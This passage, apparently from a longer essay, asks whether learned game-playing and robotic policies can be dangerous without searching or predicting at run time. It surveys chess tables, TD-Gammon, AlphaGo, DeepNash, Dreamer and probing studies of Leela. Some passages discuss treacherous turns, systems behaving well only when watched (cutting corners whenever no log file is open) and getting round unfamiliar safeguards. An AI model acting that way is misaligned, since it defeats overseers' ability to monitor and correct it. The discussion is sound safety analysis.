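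Demski accepts that putting search inside a controller is the best known way to make it very powerful, but thinks systems start to resemble agents before they reach that stage. A learned system might then optimise powerfully without any internal selection. Demski suggests it could be severely misaligned, though not through an explicitly planned treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while people can still stop it and turns against them once they can't. Demski adds that nobody understood learned optimisers well enough to be confident about this.

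Hubinger and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that training could produce such systems, because it favours compact programs and a search procedure is a compact way to express a complicated policy. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that a neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer. If a network is limited to 50 sequential steps, for example, examining each candidate takes computation that it could have used to make a better first guess. The post predicts that training will produce something more like a large collection of rules of thumb, except in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes.

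The post also suggests that search and control could both be lethal at the limit of capability. Its author's intuition is that, at any given level below that limit, search is more brittle than control and more likely to go catastrophically wrong in new situations. If so, a policy without search could be safer than an equally capable one with search, but still dangerous.

In a comment, the author applies this to AlphaZero's policy network, with less confidence. The network probably doesn't search, but it learned to imitate the results of a search, so it may go wrong in similar ways. This gives a reason to care about a system's history even if only the deployed system causes harm. People can rarely test a system in every situation it will meet, and knowing how it was made may help them predict its behavior in the others.

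### Which dangers need prediction while acting

Demski's remark about treacherous turns implies that the answer differs from one danger to another. Extending it to other cases gives a rough sorting:

| Danger | Does the system have to predict consequences while it acts? |
|---|---|
| Carrying out a harmful routine well, in situations like those in training | No |
| Pushing steadily towards a bad outcome by correcting whatever gets in the way | No, if feedback shows it what to correct |
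| Behaving well only when people are watching | No, if training taught it to react to signs of being watched |
| Planning to turn against its overseers at a later opportunity | Yes |
| Getting round a safeguard unlike any in its training | Usually, unless an old habit happens to work or it can afford repeated failures |

A system could behave well only under observation without considering what an observer would do. Suppose developers penalise a system for cutting corners, but only catch it when a log file is open. It could learn to cut corners whenever no log file is open, much as an endgame table gives different moves for different positions. This would look like a scheme to an investigator, but the behaviour alone would not prove that the system had considered the investigator's response.

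Search seems to add most when a system meets a safeguard it has never encountered. *Agents are dangerous* argues that a system with general-purpose search can optimise anything that its model of the world covers. A policy without search is limited to what it can generalise from training. If it has learned a harmful routine that depends on an unlocked door, it may have no useful response when someone locks the door, whereas a planner could look for a window.

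The chess results are most relevant to the danger of a well-executed routine, because they show great skill at a fixed task in familiar conditions. The evidence about steady pressure towards a bad outcome is mostly by analogy. Plants and thermostats show that feedback can achieve a lot without search, but neither poses much danger. Removing search and prediction from a deployed system would probably give the most protection against planned betrayal and improvised escapes, and much less against harmful habits the system had already learned.

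### Whether every designed object would have foresight

Defenders of the run-time claim can also object that the opposing account seems to attribute foresight to too many things. If search during training gives a policy foresight, then a bottle cap should have foresight too, because its designer predicted that it would keep the water in. The same would be true of bridges, doorstops and anything else that somebody designed with a result in mind.

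The natural reply is that an engine's labels contain far more specific information than a design does, because they encode the consequences of particular moves in particular positions. Lichess' *chess-position-evaluations*, a public dataset of about a billion rows, shows the search behind such labels. In one row, Black is to move in an ending with a rook and bishop on each side. The engine examined about 4.2 billion positions, reached a search depth of 46, and recorded a line of ten half-moves starting with a king move. It scored the position at 0.69 of a pawn, which the formula used for ChessBench would convert to a winning chance of about 56%. Moving one pawn could change both the line and the score.

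A network trained as in ChessBench would receive only the winning chance, without the line of moves. That number still depends on what would happen after the position. A bottle cap's designer predicted one result for all bottles of a certain kind, and the cap does the same thing on every one.

This reply works for bottle caps, but thermostats are harder. Their designers predicted that turning on the heating in a cold room would warm it, and that turning it off in a warm room would let it cool. Those are also consequences of particular actions in particular situations. A thermostat then differs from a seven-piece endgame table in the number of situations its makers distinguished, which is two for the thermostat and more than 400 trillion for the table. That's an enormous difference in degree, and any line between them would be somewhat arbitrary.

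How much this matters depends on the version of the objection. Some people may mean only that prediction took place while somebody was making the policy. They can accept that the same is true of thermostats, which has no strange implications. The absurdity arises only if the foresight passes into the finished object, so that the thermostat on the wall now foresees a warm room. The charge therefore succeeds against the idea that a policy predicts consequences by inheritance, but it leaves the objection to the whole-history claim intact.

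### Whether stored answers can cover an open world

A critic can object that endgame tables show little about dangerous systems. The tables work because endgames have few enough positions to list in advance, and nobody could list all the situations a dangerous system would face in the world.

The numbers for chess alone support this. Tromp's *John's Chess Playground* estimates that there are about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, based on a random sample of 2 million positions that Tromp and others checked for legality. The seven-piece table has about 4.2 × 10^14 positions, or roughly one for every 10^30 legal positions. At 0.35 bits per position, a table for all of chess would need about 2 × 10^43 bytes.

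Even one more piece is a serious obstacle, because there are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions with eight pieces, nearly a hundred times as many as with seven. Ronald de Man, who wrote the program that generates the Syzygy tables, released another in 2026 that can in principle handle eight pieces. De Man, writing as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, estimates that the full set would take 1.5 to 2 petabytes and doesn't expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030.

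Counting legal positions overstates the problem, though, because most of them never come up. Lichess reports that its partial eight-piece table contains 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions but covers about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. The table includes only positions where at least one pair of pawns face each other on the same file. Every game begins with eight such pairs, and one often survives. Similarly, a policy can be dangerous even if it covers only the situations people commonly put it in.

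Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, worked out when a program is too short to be a lookup table. The post contributes to work on the agent-like structure problem, which *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes as the task of showing that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Lookup tables are the standard counterexample, so it helps to know how large they have to be. Solving the problem would count against the run-time claim, at least for very capable systems.

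Harwood considers a table that stores some code for every input and every output. Suppose it has m entries in total, half of them inputs and half outputs. If string i appears nᵢ times and its code has lᵢ bits, the table needs Σ nᵢlᵢ bits. For a program to tell where one code ends and the next begins, the code lengths must satisfy Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1. The total is smallest when lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ), which gives frequent strings the shortest codes. The minimum size is therefore

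L = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ).

A lookup table grows with every new input, whereas a program that calculates the answers stays the same length. Harwood describes a program of one million bits that seems to add a thousand zeros to whatever string it receives. If all the strings are different, a table of that size has room for about 63,000 entries, or 31,500 inputs with their outputs. A program that gives correct answers for more inputs than that can't be such a table.

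The formula does not apply to endgame tables. It would require at least 50 bits for each seven-piece position, but Syzygy uses 0.35. Endgame tables need less space because they calculate an address from the position and store only the result there. A commenter pointed out that a program could similarly transform its input before looking it up. Harwood agreed that ruling out a table anywhere inside a program would require counting distinct outputs instead of inputs.

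The conclusion still holds for the largest ChessBench network. Its 270 million parameters occupy about 8.6 billion bits if each takes 32 bits. The network can evaluate any legal position, so a table of the same size would have to store the evaluations of more than 10^34 positions in each bit. That would be possible only if the evaluations followed extremely strong patterns, and using those patterns to produce the evaluations would amount to calculating them.

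The same reasoning counters the objection that a trained policy cannot handle an open world. *Counting Arguments and AI* discusses an argument by van Rooij and coauthors that learning to converse like a human is intractable because a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. The post replies that behaviours resemble one another, so a system doesn't have to learn each one separately. Networks can use these resemblances, as the ChessBench network did when it solved puzzles that were not in its training data.

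But this answer weakens the run-time claim, because the endgame table example can't show that a network that calculates its answers does so without looking ahead.

Harwood also gives a practical reason to care about a program's internal workings. Two programs can behave the same on every tested input and differently on others, so knowing how they work helps to predict what they will do outside the tests. Harwood adds that if rewarding a certain behaviour tends to produce agent-like structure, developers might do well to avoid rewarding that behaviour even where it is harmless, because the same structure could be dangerous elsewhere.

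## The view that learning from outcomes is not prediction

The objection assumes that training involved some foresight that the finished policy can use. This was true of the networks that copied Stockfish or AlphaZero's searches. But a learner can also improve by trial and error. It acts, observes the outcome, and becomes more or less likely to act that way again. On one view, this kind of learning only records past outcomes without predicting future ones, so training provides no foresight for the resulting policy to use.

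Natural selection can produce adaptations without predicting which traits will be useful. In 1943 the biologists Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria and exposed each one to a virus that kills them. If contact with the virus had made some bacteria resistant, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors. Instead, most had few or none, and a small number had very many. In those cultures, a resistant mutant had appeared by chance several generations before the virus was added, and its descendants had multiplied.

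Selection can produce dangerous results. The parasite that causes sleeping sickness has a coat made mostly of one protein, and its genome contains very many variants of that protein. As the patient builds up antibodies against the current coat, the few parasites that happen to have switched coats survive and multiply. The disease is usually fatal without treatment, yet no part of this process predicts what the immune system will do. The whole-history claim therefore holds for at least some living things, if a parasite's persistence counts as competence. This leaves open whether artificial trial and error in AI resembles natural selection in this respect, and how much competence it can produce without search.

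### Searching in the territory and searching in a map

John Wentworth, in *search in territory vs search in map*, distinguishes optimising over things in the world from optimising over things in a model. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They could search in the territory with a balance scale, comparing each rock with the reference weight and then, if it isn't too heavy, with the best rock so far, keeping the heavier of the two. Or they could search in a map by weighing every rock, entering the weights in a spreadsheet, running the same procedure on the numbers, and then finding the right rock in the pile.

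The two searches can use the same algorithm but apply it to different things. A map, here a spreadsheet of the rocks' weights, takes more effort to make and introduces new sources of error, such as a badly calibrated scale or a mistyped number. But "maps generalize", as Wentworth puts it: people can use the same spreadsheet to answer many other questions about the rocks, including ones nobody had thought of when they weighed them.

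Thermostats and heat-seeking missiles are on the territory side of this distinction, and route planners are on the map side. Evolution is harder to classify. In an account of selection and control, Demski treated it as a selection process because all possible DNA sequences form a natural set of alternatives. Wentworth replies that evolution samples only a tiny part of that set, and that the complete set exists only in a model. The organisms that evolution does sample are all in the territory.

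Several commenters doubted that the line is sharp. One argued that a map is a physical object too, so the two searches differ only in where they store the information. Another pointed out that someone could sort the rocks with the balance before learning the reference weight. Sorting 1,000 rocks would take about 10,000 comparisons, but each new reference weight would then need only about 10, instead of 1,000 or more without sorting. The sorted row is partly a map, although the person who made it never measured or predicted anything. A policy learned by trial and error may be similar, in that earlier work in the territory saves effort later.

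MENACE, Michie's matchbox machine for noughts and crosses, searches only by playing real games. It has 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which it has a choice of moves when it plays first, counting rotations and reflections as the same position. Each box contains beads whose colours stand for the available squares. The operator finds the box that matches the board, takes out a bead at random and plays on that square. After the game, the operator returns each bead to its box with three more of the same colour for a win, or one more for a draw. After a loss, the operator leaves the beads out.

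Suppose the box for the empty board starts with four beads each for the corner, the edge and the centre, so that the machine plays in the centre a third of the time. If it plays there and wins, the box will have 7 centre beads out of 15, and the probability of playing there again rises to 47%. If it loses, the box will have 3 out of 11, and the probability falls to 27%. Boxes for later moves start with fewer beads, so one defeat changes their probabilities more, which is sensible because a late mistake is more likely to have decided the game.

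Michie played 220 games against MENACE in two eight-hour sessions. The machine soon learned to force draws, and by the end Michie was losing more games than he won. The boxes contain no description of what follows from a move. If seven of the 15 beads in a box are for the centre, the machine will play there about 47% of the time, but that figure is not an estimate of how often the centre wins. MENACE is a very small example of competence, but it learns without forecasting.

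### Why board games blur the distinction

A program that learns by playing against itself is harder to classify, because a simulated game of chess is also a real game. The rules determine exactly what position follows each move, so the simulation leaves nothing out.

The opponent in self-play does stand in for the players the program will later face, who don't play as it does. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) treat this as a practical problem in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, and make their learner keep exploring so that it doesn't adapt too closely to its own style of play.

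In AlphaGo, the program that beat Fan Hui, self-play games differed little from look-ahead. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that the program's search partly judged a position by playing a quick game from there to the end and noting who won. The program had also done this in training, when it played games against itself. Both procedures apply the rules repeatedly and use the result, but in the search the result helps choose a move in a game still in progress, while in training it changes a network that will choose moves in later games.

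AlphaGo's value network learned from this kind of experience, using 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. In a single evaluation of a new position, it estimated the likely winner almost as accurately as AlphaGo could by playing out games from that position with its strong policy, using 15,000 times less computation.

Someone who raises the objection can fairly call self-play a rehearsal for future games. The reply is that a rehearsal is an event, not a forecast. A boxer who has sparred for a thousand rounds hasn't predicted the next fight. The rules only supplied positions and results that an opponent with a real board could have supplied, as with the noughts-and-crosses table filled by self-play.

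The distinction is much clearer for robots that learn in simulators, because no real robot falls when the simulated one does. In 2019 Hwangbo and colleagues trained a policy in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and ran it on the real machine. They found the robot's motors hard to describe with equations, so they trained a separate network on measurements from the real motors and built it into the simulator. The policy's success on the real robot depended on how well the simulator predicted the robot's behaviour.

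Dreamer, a family of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also learns the simulator. The agent first learns to compress its observations into a compact state and to predict the next state and reward. It then practises on short sequences of predicted states, usually about 15 steps long, and relies on a value estimate for what would happen after that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this method, "latent imagination", among the main uses of learned models. When the agent acts, it uses the policy it learned this way without having to run these sequences again.

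The idea of displaced foresight fits Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) better than it fits any chess network that learned from its own games. Dreamer 4 learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, and practised only inside that model, which could be wrong about the real game. It could then obtain diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, although it succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts.

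### Whether a value estimate is a prediction

Many learners that never simulate the future still keep value estimates, which their builders call predictions. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, is a good test of whether that term is accurate. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains that the dice make deep search impractical in backgammon. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so every turn multiplies the number of continuations by several hundred.

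TD-Gammon instead uses a network that takes in a position and estimates the chance of each possible result. The program looks at the position after every legal move and plays the move with the best estimate. During training, it plays both sides and changes the network's weights w after each turn:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed from k = 1 to t.

Y(t) is the estimate at turn t, and α sets the pace of learning. The gradient ∇Y(k) gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate from turn k. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 60% to 70% in one turn, the rule raises the earlier estimate slightly. It also raises the estimates from the turns before that, but by less the further back they are. If λ is 0.5, each turn further back counts half as much. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

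The first version of the network received only the positions of the pieces. After 200,000 games against itself, it was about as strong as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used features designed with expert knowledge. Adding those features produced TD-Gammon 1.0, which lost 13 points in 51 games against three of the world's best players, or about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.1 came within one point of a former world champion over 40 games. But the 2.0 series also added a two-ply search and much more training, so only version 1.0 shows what learning achieved without search beyond the next move.

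Someone who thinks that such a network only records the past could compare its estimates to a cricketer's batting average, which summarises past innings and becomes a forecast only when a selector uses it to pick the next team. This describes the noughts-and-crosses table reasonably well, since the table stored the average result of each move. It is less convincing for TD-Gammon, which produces estimates for new positions and learns from later estimates before anyone knows the result. Tesauro describes the method as learning from the difference between "temporally successive predictions", and it seems natural to read the estimates as predictions.

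Learning by trial and error doesn't need such estimates, though. In AlphaGo's self-play stage, the policy p changed in proportion to

z · ∂ ln p(a|s)/∂ρ,

where ρ stands for the network's parameters and z is +1 if the side that made the move went on to win and −1 if it lost. Every move in a won game becomes more likely and every move in a lost game becomes less likely, just as in MENACE. Other researchers later trained a backgammon network by a method even closer to natural selection. They made small random changes to the network, played the changed version against the original, and shifted the original towards the changed version if it won. The network learned to play respectably, although it didn't reach TD-Gammon's standard.

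The whole-history claim therefore has a stricter version, that dangerous competence can arise without any forecast of results, and a weaker version, that it can arise without simulating future states. MENACE and natural selection are examples of learning without such forecasts. Most strong modern systems can support the weaker version at best, because they use value estimates in training even if they choose their moves without them.

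Value estimates also tend to be less far-sighted than the word "prediction" may suggest. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the usual tree search in trained MuZero agents with a breadth-first search, which compares all available actions by estimated value, including ones the policy would almost never choose. Performance collapsed, even when the search used a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions and picking the highest-valued one worked much worse than following the policy. The researchers think the estimates were poor for actions the agents had rarely taken, as one would expect if the estimates were closely tied to the agents' experience.

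### How strong play can get without tree search in training

Since AlphaGo, evidence has steadily grown that a program can play strongly without search even if it was trained without tree search. If tree search in training were necessary for this, it wouldn't matter much whether self-play counts as prediction.

AlphaGo's policy network began by learning to predict human players' moves from about 30 million positions, and chose the same move as the player 57% of the time. The players presumably looked ahead when they chose their moves, so the network probably inherited some of their foresight. But Silver and colleagues then improved it without any search, by having it play against earlier versions of itself and learn from the results. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only copied people. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that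 ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best previous network trained only on human games had won 11% against Pachi.

*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) provides a closer comparison with search. Its agent uses a learned model to look one step ahead during training, but acts directly from its policy. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 1,041%, where 100% is the average human score, compared with 1,047% for MuZero with full tree search. In 9×9 Go, it won about 75% of its games against Pachi, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. It remained weaker than an agent that used tree search throughout, and adding search only at the end closed part of the gap.

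Muesli shows that an agent needs prediction but not deep search. Its model, like MuZero's, doesn't generate images of future screens. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) likens such a model to a hidden layer of a neural network, which learns whatever helps predict values. Muesli's policy update looked only one step ahead, but the agent did better when its model learned to predict five steps ahead instead of one. Hessel and colleagues suggest that learning to predict further ahead gives the network better internal representations. Prediction can apparently help a policy even when the agent doesn't use it to compare moves.

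In their ablations, Hamrick and colleagues also tested search after training. Across the seven tasks other than Go, agents that searched while acting scored 7.4 percentage points higher than agents that didn't. Extending the search to 625 simulations made the median score 4.7 points worse than the baseline, possibly because errors in the learned model added up. Even with a perfect simulator, extra search typically added only about two points. The researchers concluded that many popular tasks may not require sophisticated reasoning. Success without search on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a policy could succeed without search on harder ones.

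Stratego is a harder test because each player arranges 40 pieces in secret and the game has around 10^535 possible states. The aim is to capture the opponent's flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program trained entirely by self-play, without human games, tree search or an explicit model of the opponent. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon website, which put it third in the site's all-time rankings.

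DeepNash's learning rule comes from a model of natural selection called replicator dynamics:

dπ(a)/dτ = π(a) [Q(a) − Σ π(b) Q(b)].

Here π(a) is the probability of choosing action a, and Q(a) is its expected payoff. The sum is the average payoff across all actions, so an action that does better than average becomes more likely, just as animals with above-average fitness become more common. If two actions each have a 50% probability and their payoffs are +0.2 and −0.2, the first action's probability grows at a rate of 0.1 and the second's shrinks at the same rate. In games such as matching pennies, this rule alone would make the players' strategies cycle as each player adapts to the other. DeepNash therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, lets the strategies settle, makes the result the new reference and repeats.

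The comparison with natural selection isn't complete. DeepNash estimates payoffs with a value network, so it forecasts results in training, and its final policy also relies on some rules that filter out obvious mistakes. But it learned behavior that people would usually attribute to foresight. In one game, it chased an opponent's piece of rank 8 with a lowly Scout, as if the Scout were the strongest piece on the board. The opponent moved a Spy into position to capture the Scout, and lost it. Perolat and colleagues call this bluffing, but note that they are describing the play as a human observer might. A policy can evidently learn to mislead an opponent even though nobody gave it a way to represent what the opponent believes.

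Work in 2026 has strengthened the case. KLENT, the method developed by Ota and colleagues, gets rid of tree search in training by having a network estimate the value of each move directly. It then chooses moves with probabilities

π′(a|s) ∝ exp{[Q(s, a) + β ln π(a|s)] / (α + β)}.

The second term keeps the new policy close to the old one, and α keeps it from putting too much probability on a few moves. With the researchers' settings of α = 0.03 and β = 0.1, two moves that start out equally likely but differ in estimated value by 0.1 would get probabilities of 68% and 32%. The learner makes this change without examining what either move leads to.

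Averaged over five board games, KLENT needed 75 million simulator evaluations to win half its games against fixed opponents. The best competing method, a version of AlphaZero with a more efficient search, needed 300 million. All the programs played without search in this test. KLENT's advantage was largest in games with many legal moves, where search takes a lot of computation. It also learned about as efficiently as AlphaZero in full-sized Go. Ota and colleagues note that they measured efficiency, so their results don't rule out search winning with far more computing power.

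*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* reports a related result for Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, where errors can be measured exactly using perfect solvers. A network that learned by looking one move ahead estimated values more accurately than one trained by AlphaZero's method. Looking one move ahead doesn't require tree search, but it still involves prediction because it uses the rules to produce every possible next position.

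The clearest recent case comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players expand their territory under a "fog of war" and try to capture each other's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a fairly small network of about 15 million parameters for seven days on four GPUs. The agent started from random play and learned without human games, and its only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. At first it almost never found the opponent's base, so the researchers started with the bases 2 to 6 squares apart and gradually increased the distance to between 17 and 28. The finished agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

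This agent sees only its own territory and the squares next to it, whereas a chess network gets complete and correct information before each move. The agent has to act on clues such as changes in the size of the opponent's army. Superhuman skill at a long game with hidden information therefore doesn't require tree search or a learned model of the game at any stage, though this agent did use a value estimate and a very large number of simulated games.

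Search can still make a program stronger. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), for example, describes a later Stratego program called Ataraxos. Ataraxos trains its networks by self-play and then searches during the game, using a network that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces.

Full-sized chess is the main gap in this evidence. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses self-play without search to improve a chess network, arguing that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one. But it begins with what it describes as the strongest starting point available, a Leela network that had already learned from search. The strongest search-free chess players therefore still learned partly from tree search, although results in other games suggest that it may not be necessary.

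### Learning only from real trials

Simulators matter in these results mainly because they let a learner run many trials quickly. The Generals.io simulator can play nearly 43 million turns per second on a single GPU. At the online game's pace of half a second per turn, one second of that play would take about eight months. A learner without a simulator gets far fewer attempts, and its failures happen in the real world.

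Some robots have learned this way. In 2018 Haarnoja and colleagues taught Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk in about two hours of real-world practice, without a simulator or a predictive model. Although it had practised only on flat ground, it could then handle slopes and small obstacles. Smith and colleagues later taught another four-legged robot to walk in about twenty minutes. Both methods used a value estimate, so they support only the weaker version of the whole-history claim.

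Kalashnikov and colleagues' QT-Opt, also from 2018, learned to pick up objects from about 580,000 real attempts by seven robot arms. It succeeded in 96% of attempts with objects it hadn't practised on, and learned to try again when an object slipped. QT-Opt picks each movement by comparing the estimated values of many candidates, so it forecasts success every time it acts, but it doesn't predict the next camera image.

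Real practice doesn't guarantee that a learner makes no predictions. In 2022 Wu and colleagues used a version of Dreamer to teach a robot dog to get up from its back and walk within an hour. All the data came from the real robot, but much of the learning took place in a model that it built from those data. Learning without a simulator and learning without a predictive model are therefore separate conditions:

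| System | Teacher | Tree search | Simulator or game program in training | Learned predictive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MENACE | None | None | None | None |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | None | None beyond the next move | Yes | None |
| AlphaGo's self-play policy | Human games at first | None | Yes | None |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | Human games at first | None | Yes | None |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | None | None | Yes | None |
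| MuZero | Its own search | In training and play | Yes | Yes |
| Muesli | None | One step ahead in training | Yes | Yes |
| DeepNash | None | None | Yes | None |
| KLENT | None | None in training | Yes | None |
| Generals.io agent | None | None | Yes | None |
| Dreamer 4 | Human recordings | None | None apart from its own model | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues' robot dog | None | None | None apart from its own model | Yes |
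| Minitaur | None | None | None | None |

MENACE and Minitaur are the only systems here with nothing in the last four columns, and neither is dangerous. People also did much of the work of training Minitaur, by deciding what to reward and putting the robot back in place between attempts. The engineers' foresight is part of Minitaur's history only in the sense that foresight is part of the history of any designed object, such as a bottle cap.

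More capable robots tend to rely on human teachers. In 2024 Luo and colleagues trained robot arms to do jobs such as assembling parts of a computer. Learning most tasks took one to two and a half hours of real practice, but people also demonstrated the tasks and corrected the robots during training. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained its model π*0.6 on demonstrations, corrections and the robots' own attempts. The company reported that learning from experience more than doubled the rate at which the robots completed some of the hardest tasks. The people giving the demonstrations knew what they were trying to bring about, so these systems may have inherited some human foresight.

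Real trials are much easier and faster to run when the task is digital. A news site can show different headlines to different readers and keep whichever gets the most clicks, repeating this thousands of times a day. If misleading headlines get more clicks, the process will favour them without a simulator, a model of readers or any forecast of how the headlines will affect public opinion. The harm is modest, but the example shows how the whole-history claim could apply to a harmful system that somebody might build. The process needs many attempts, quick feedback and failures that don't end it, so it could not learn to do something it had only one chance to get right.

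## Whether the networks look ahead while they play

A search-free network carries out a long calculation between receiving a position and returning a move. In one version of Leela, the calculation runs through 15 layers, each working on the results of the layer before. A calculation of that length could follow a line of play for a few moves, though people on both sides of this dispute have mostly assumed that a search-free network predicts nothing when it chooses a move. Researchers have looked inside several networks to find out whether they look ahead.

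### How researchers look inside

The Leela networks in these studies are transformers, the design behind most language models. Leela processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes the word fragments in a text. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every square, and attention heads pass information between squares. The network finally scores each move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Researchers can therefore study what the network stores on a particular square and where that information goes next.

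Probing tests what information a network's activations contain. Researchers train a small separate program, a probe, to read something from the activations, such as the move the player will make after the opponent's reply. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. The probe might also compute the answer itself, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on a network with random weights.

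Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers take a position with one winning move and make a copy with a small change, such as an extra pawn, so that the move no longer wins. They run the network on both positions, then run it on the original again with the activations for one square in one layer replaced by those from the copy. If the winning move becomes much less likely, the network's choice depended on the activations that were replaced.

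Ablation removes part of the network, usually by setting its output to zero. In attention ablation, researchers can cut a single link between two squares and leave everything else intact.

These experiments measure effects in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives the correct move. A drop of 1.5 would lower that probability from 50% to 18%, or from 90% to 67%.

### Evidence from chess puzzles

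*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used all three methods on a Leela network with 109 million parameters. The network had learned to match the results of searches by an earlier Leela network.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a solution at least three half-moves long. They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also removed the ones that the main network got wrong, because they couldn't tell which line of play to look for in its activations. That left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. They also used the weaker network to choose the changes for patching, looking for ones that strongly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's.

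In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead when it chooses the knight move, its choice should depend on h4, where the rook will land.

The patching results fit this. When the researchers replaced the activations for the follow-up square in layer 10, the log odds of the correct move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no obvious role averaged 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50% to 37%.

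They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often passes information from the follow-up square to the square where the first move lands. The head has 4,096 links, one from every square to every square. Cutting only the link from the follow-up square to the first move's square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. Another 78 heads mainly link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers cut the links from the follow-up square in the heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while cutting the same links in heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to compute what a piece would attack from its new square before the piece moves there.

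Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the follow-up square. It gives every square y the score

s(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c,

where h(y) and h(t) are the activations for y and for the square t where the first move lands. Training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. The square with the highest score was the right one in 92% of puzzles, while a probe on a network with random weights managed 15%.

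These results come from positions that the researchers chose because they seemed likely to require look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent replies on the square where the player has just moved, often by capturing a sacrificed piece. Only 47% of the original puzzles had such a reply, and the effects were weaker in those without one. In comments on a forum post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner added that the same mechanisms seem much rarer in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

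The best-known kind of example therefore does not fully support the run-time claim. Leela's success in sharp positions seems to depend on representing a future move, but its skill in quieter positions might not.

### Calculation or recognised patterns

One participant in that discussion, p.b., argued that the network had only learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. It might learn that a knight move to g6 often wins when the enemy king is in the corner, another piece covers its escape square, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn the exceptions, such as positions where an enemy knight guards h4 or a bishop can drop back to block the check. A network that worked like this would also need information about h4, so patching that square would damage its choice of move and a probe could find the follow-up move there, even though the network had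 never worked through the line.

For p.b., the difference shows up in unfamiliar positions. If the training games never included a bishop blocking this mate, a network that relied on patterns would miss the defence. A player who calculates would find it, because the bishop can block once the rook has moved.

Jenner replied that pattern recognition and algorithms lie on a continuous range. A network might learn a rule for those exact squares, or one that also covers the mirror image, any rook mate along that file, any rook mate at all, or a rook trapping a queen. It is hard to say where along this range a pattern becomes an algorithm. Jenner put Leela somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads seem to help in many positions. p.b. answered that the argument holds without a sharp boundary, as long as clear pattern recognition could produce the same results.

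p.b. later tested the network on 1,895 composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from ordinary games. Its policy found the winning first move in just over half of them. If it had foreseen the checkmates, its value estimate should have been close to a certain win. Instead, it gave White a winning chance of about 40% in the mating problems it solved, however long the mate was, and about 30% in those it didn't. Jenner suspected that these problems were so hard that the network often chose the right move without having found the reason for it. The original study had tried to exclude such lucky answers by discarding puzzles that the weak network could solve. But Jenner also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

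Later work on the same network supports both sides. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the head in layer 12 also passes back information from moves further ahead. It responds most strongly when the opponent replies on the square where the player has just moved and the follow-up lands elsewhere. This seems to hold whether the sequence occupies half-moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. We would expect a procedure for looking ahead to use one mechanism at several depths. However, the head does little for some other sequences, and different heads matter more when the line doesn't end in checkmate, which looks more like a set of specialised tools. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

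The run-time claim faces some difficulty whichever view is right. A player who recognises a familiar mate at a glance still expects the mate, and p.b. agrees that human players do this. The disagreement mainly affects how far such foresight would extend to new situations, such as a safeguard that an agent had never encountered.

### Following one line and comparing several

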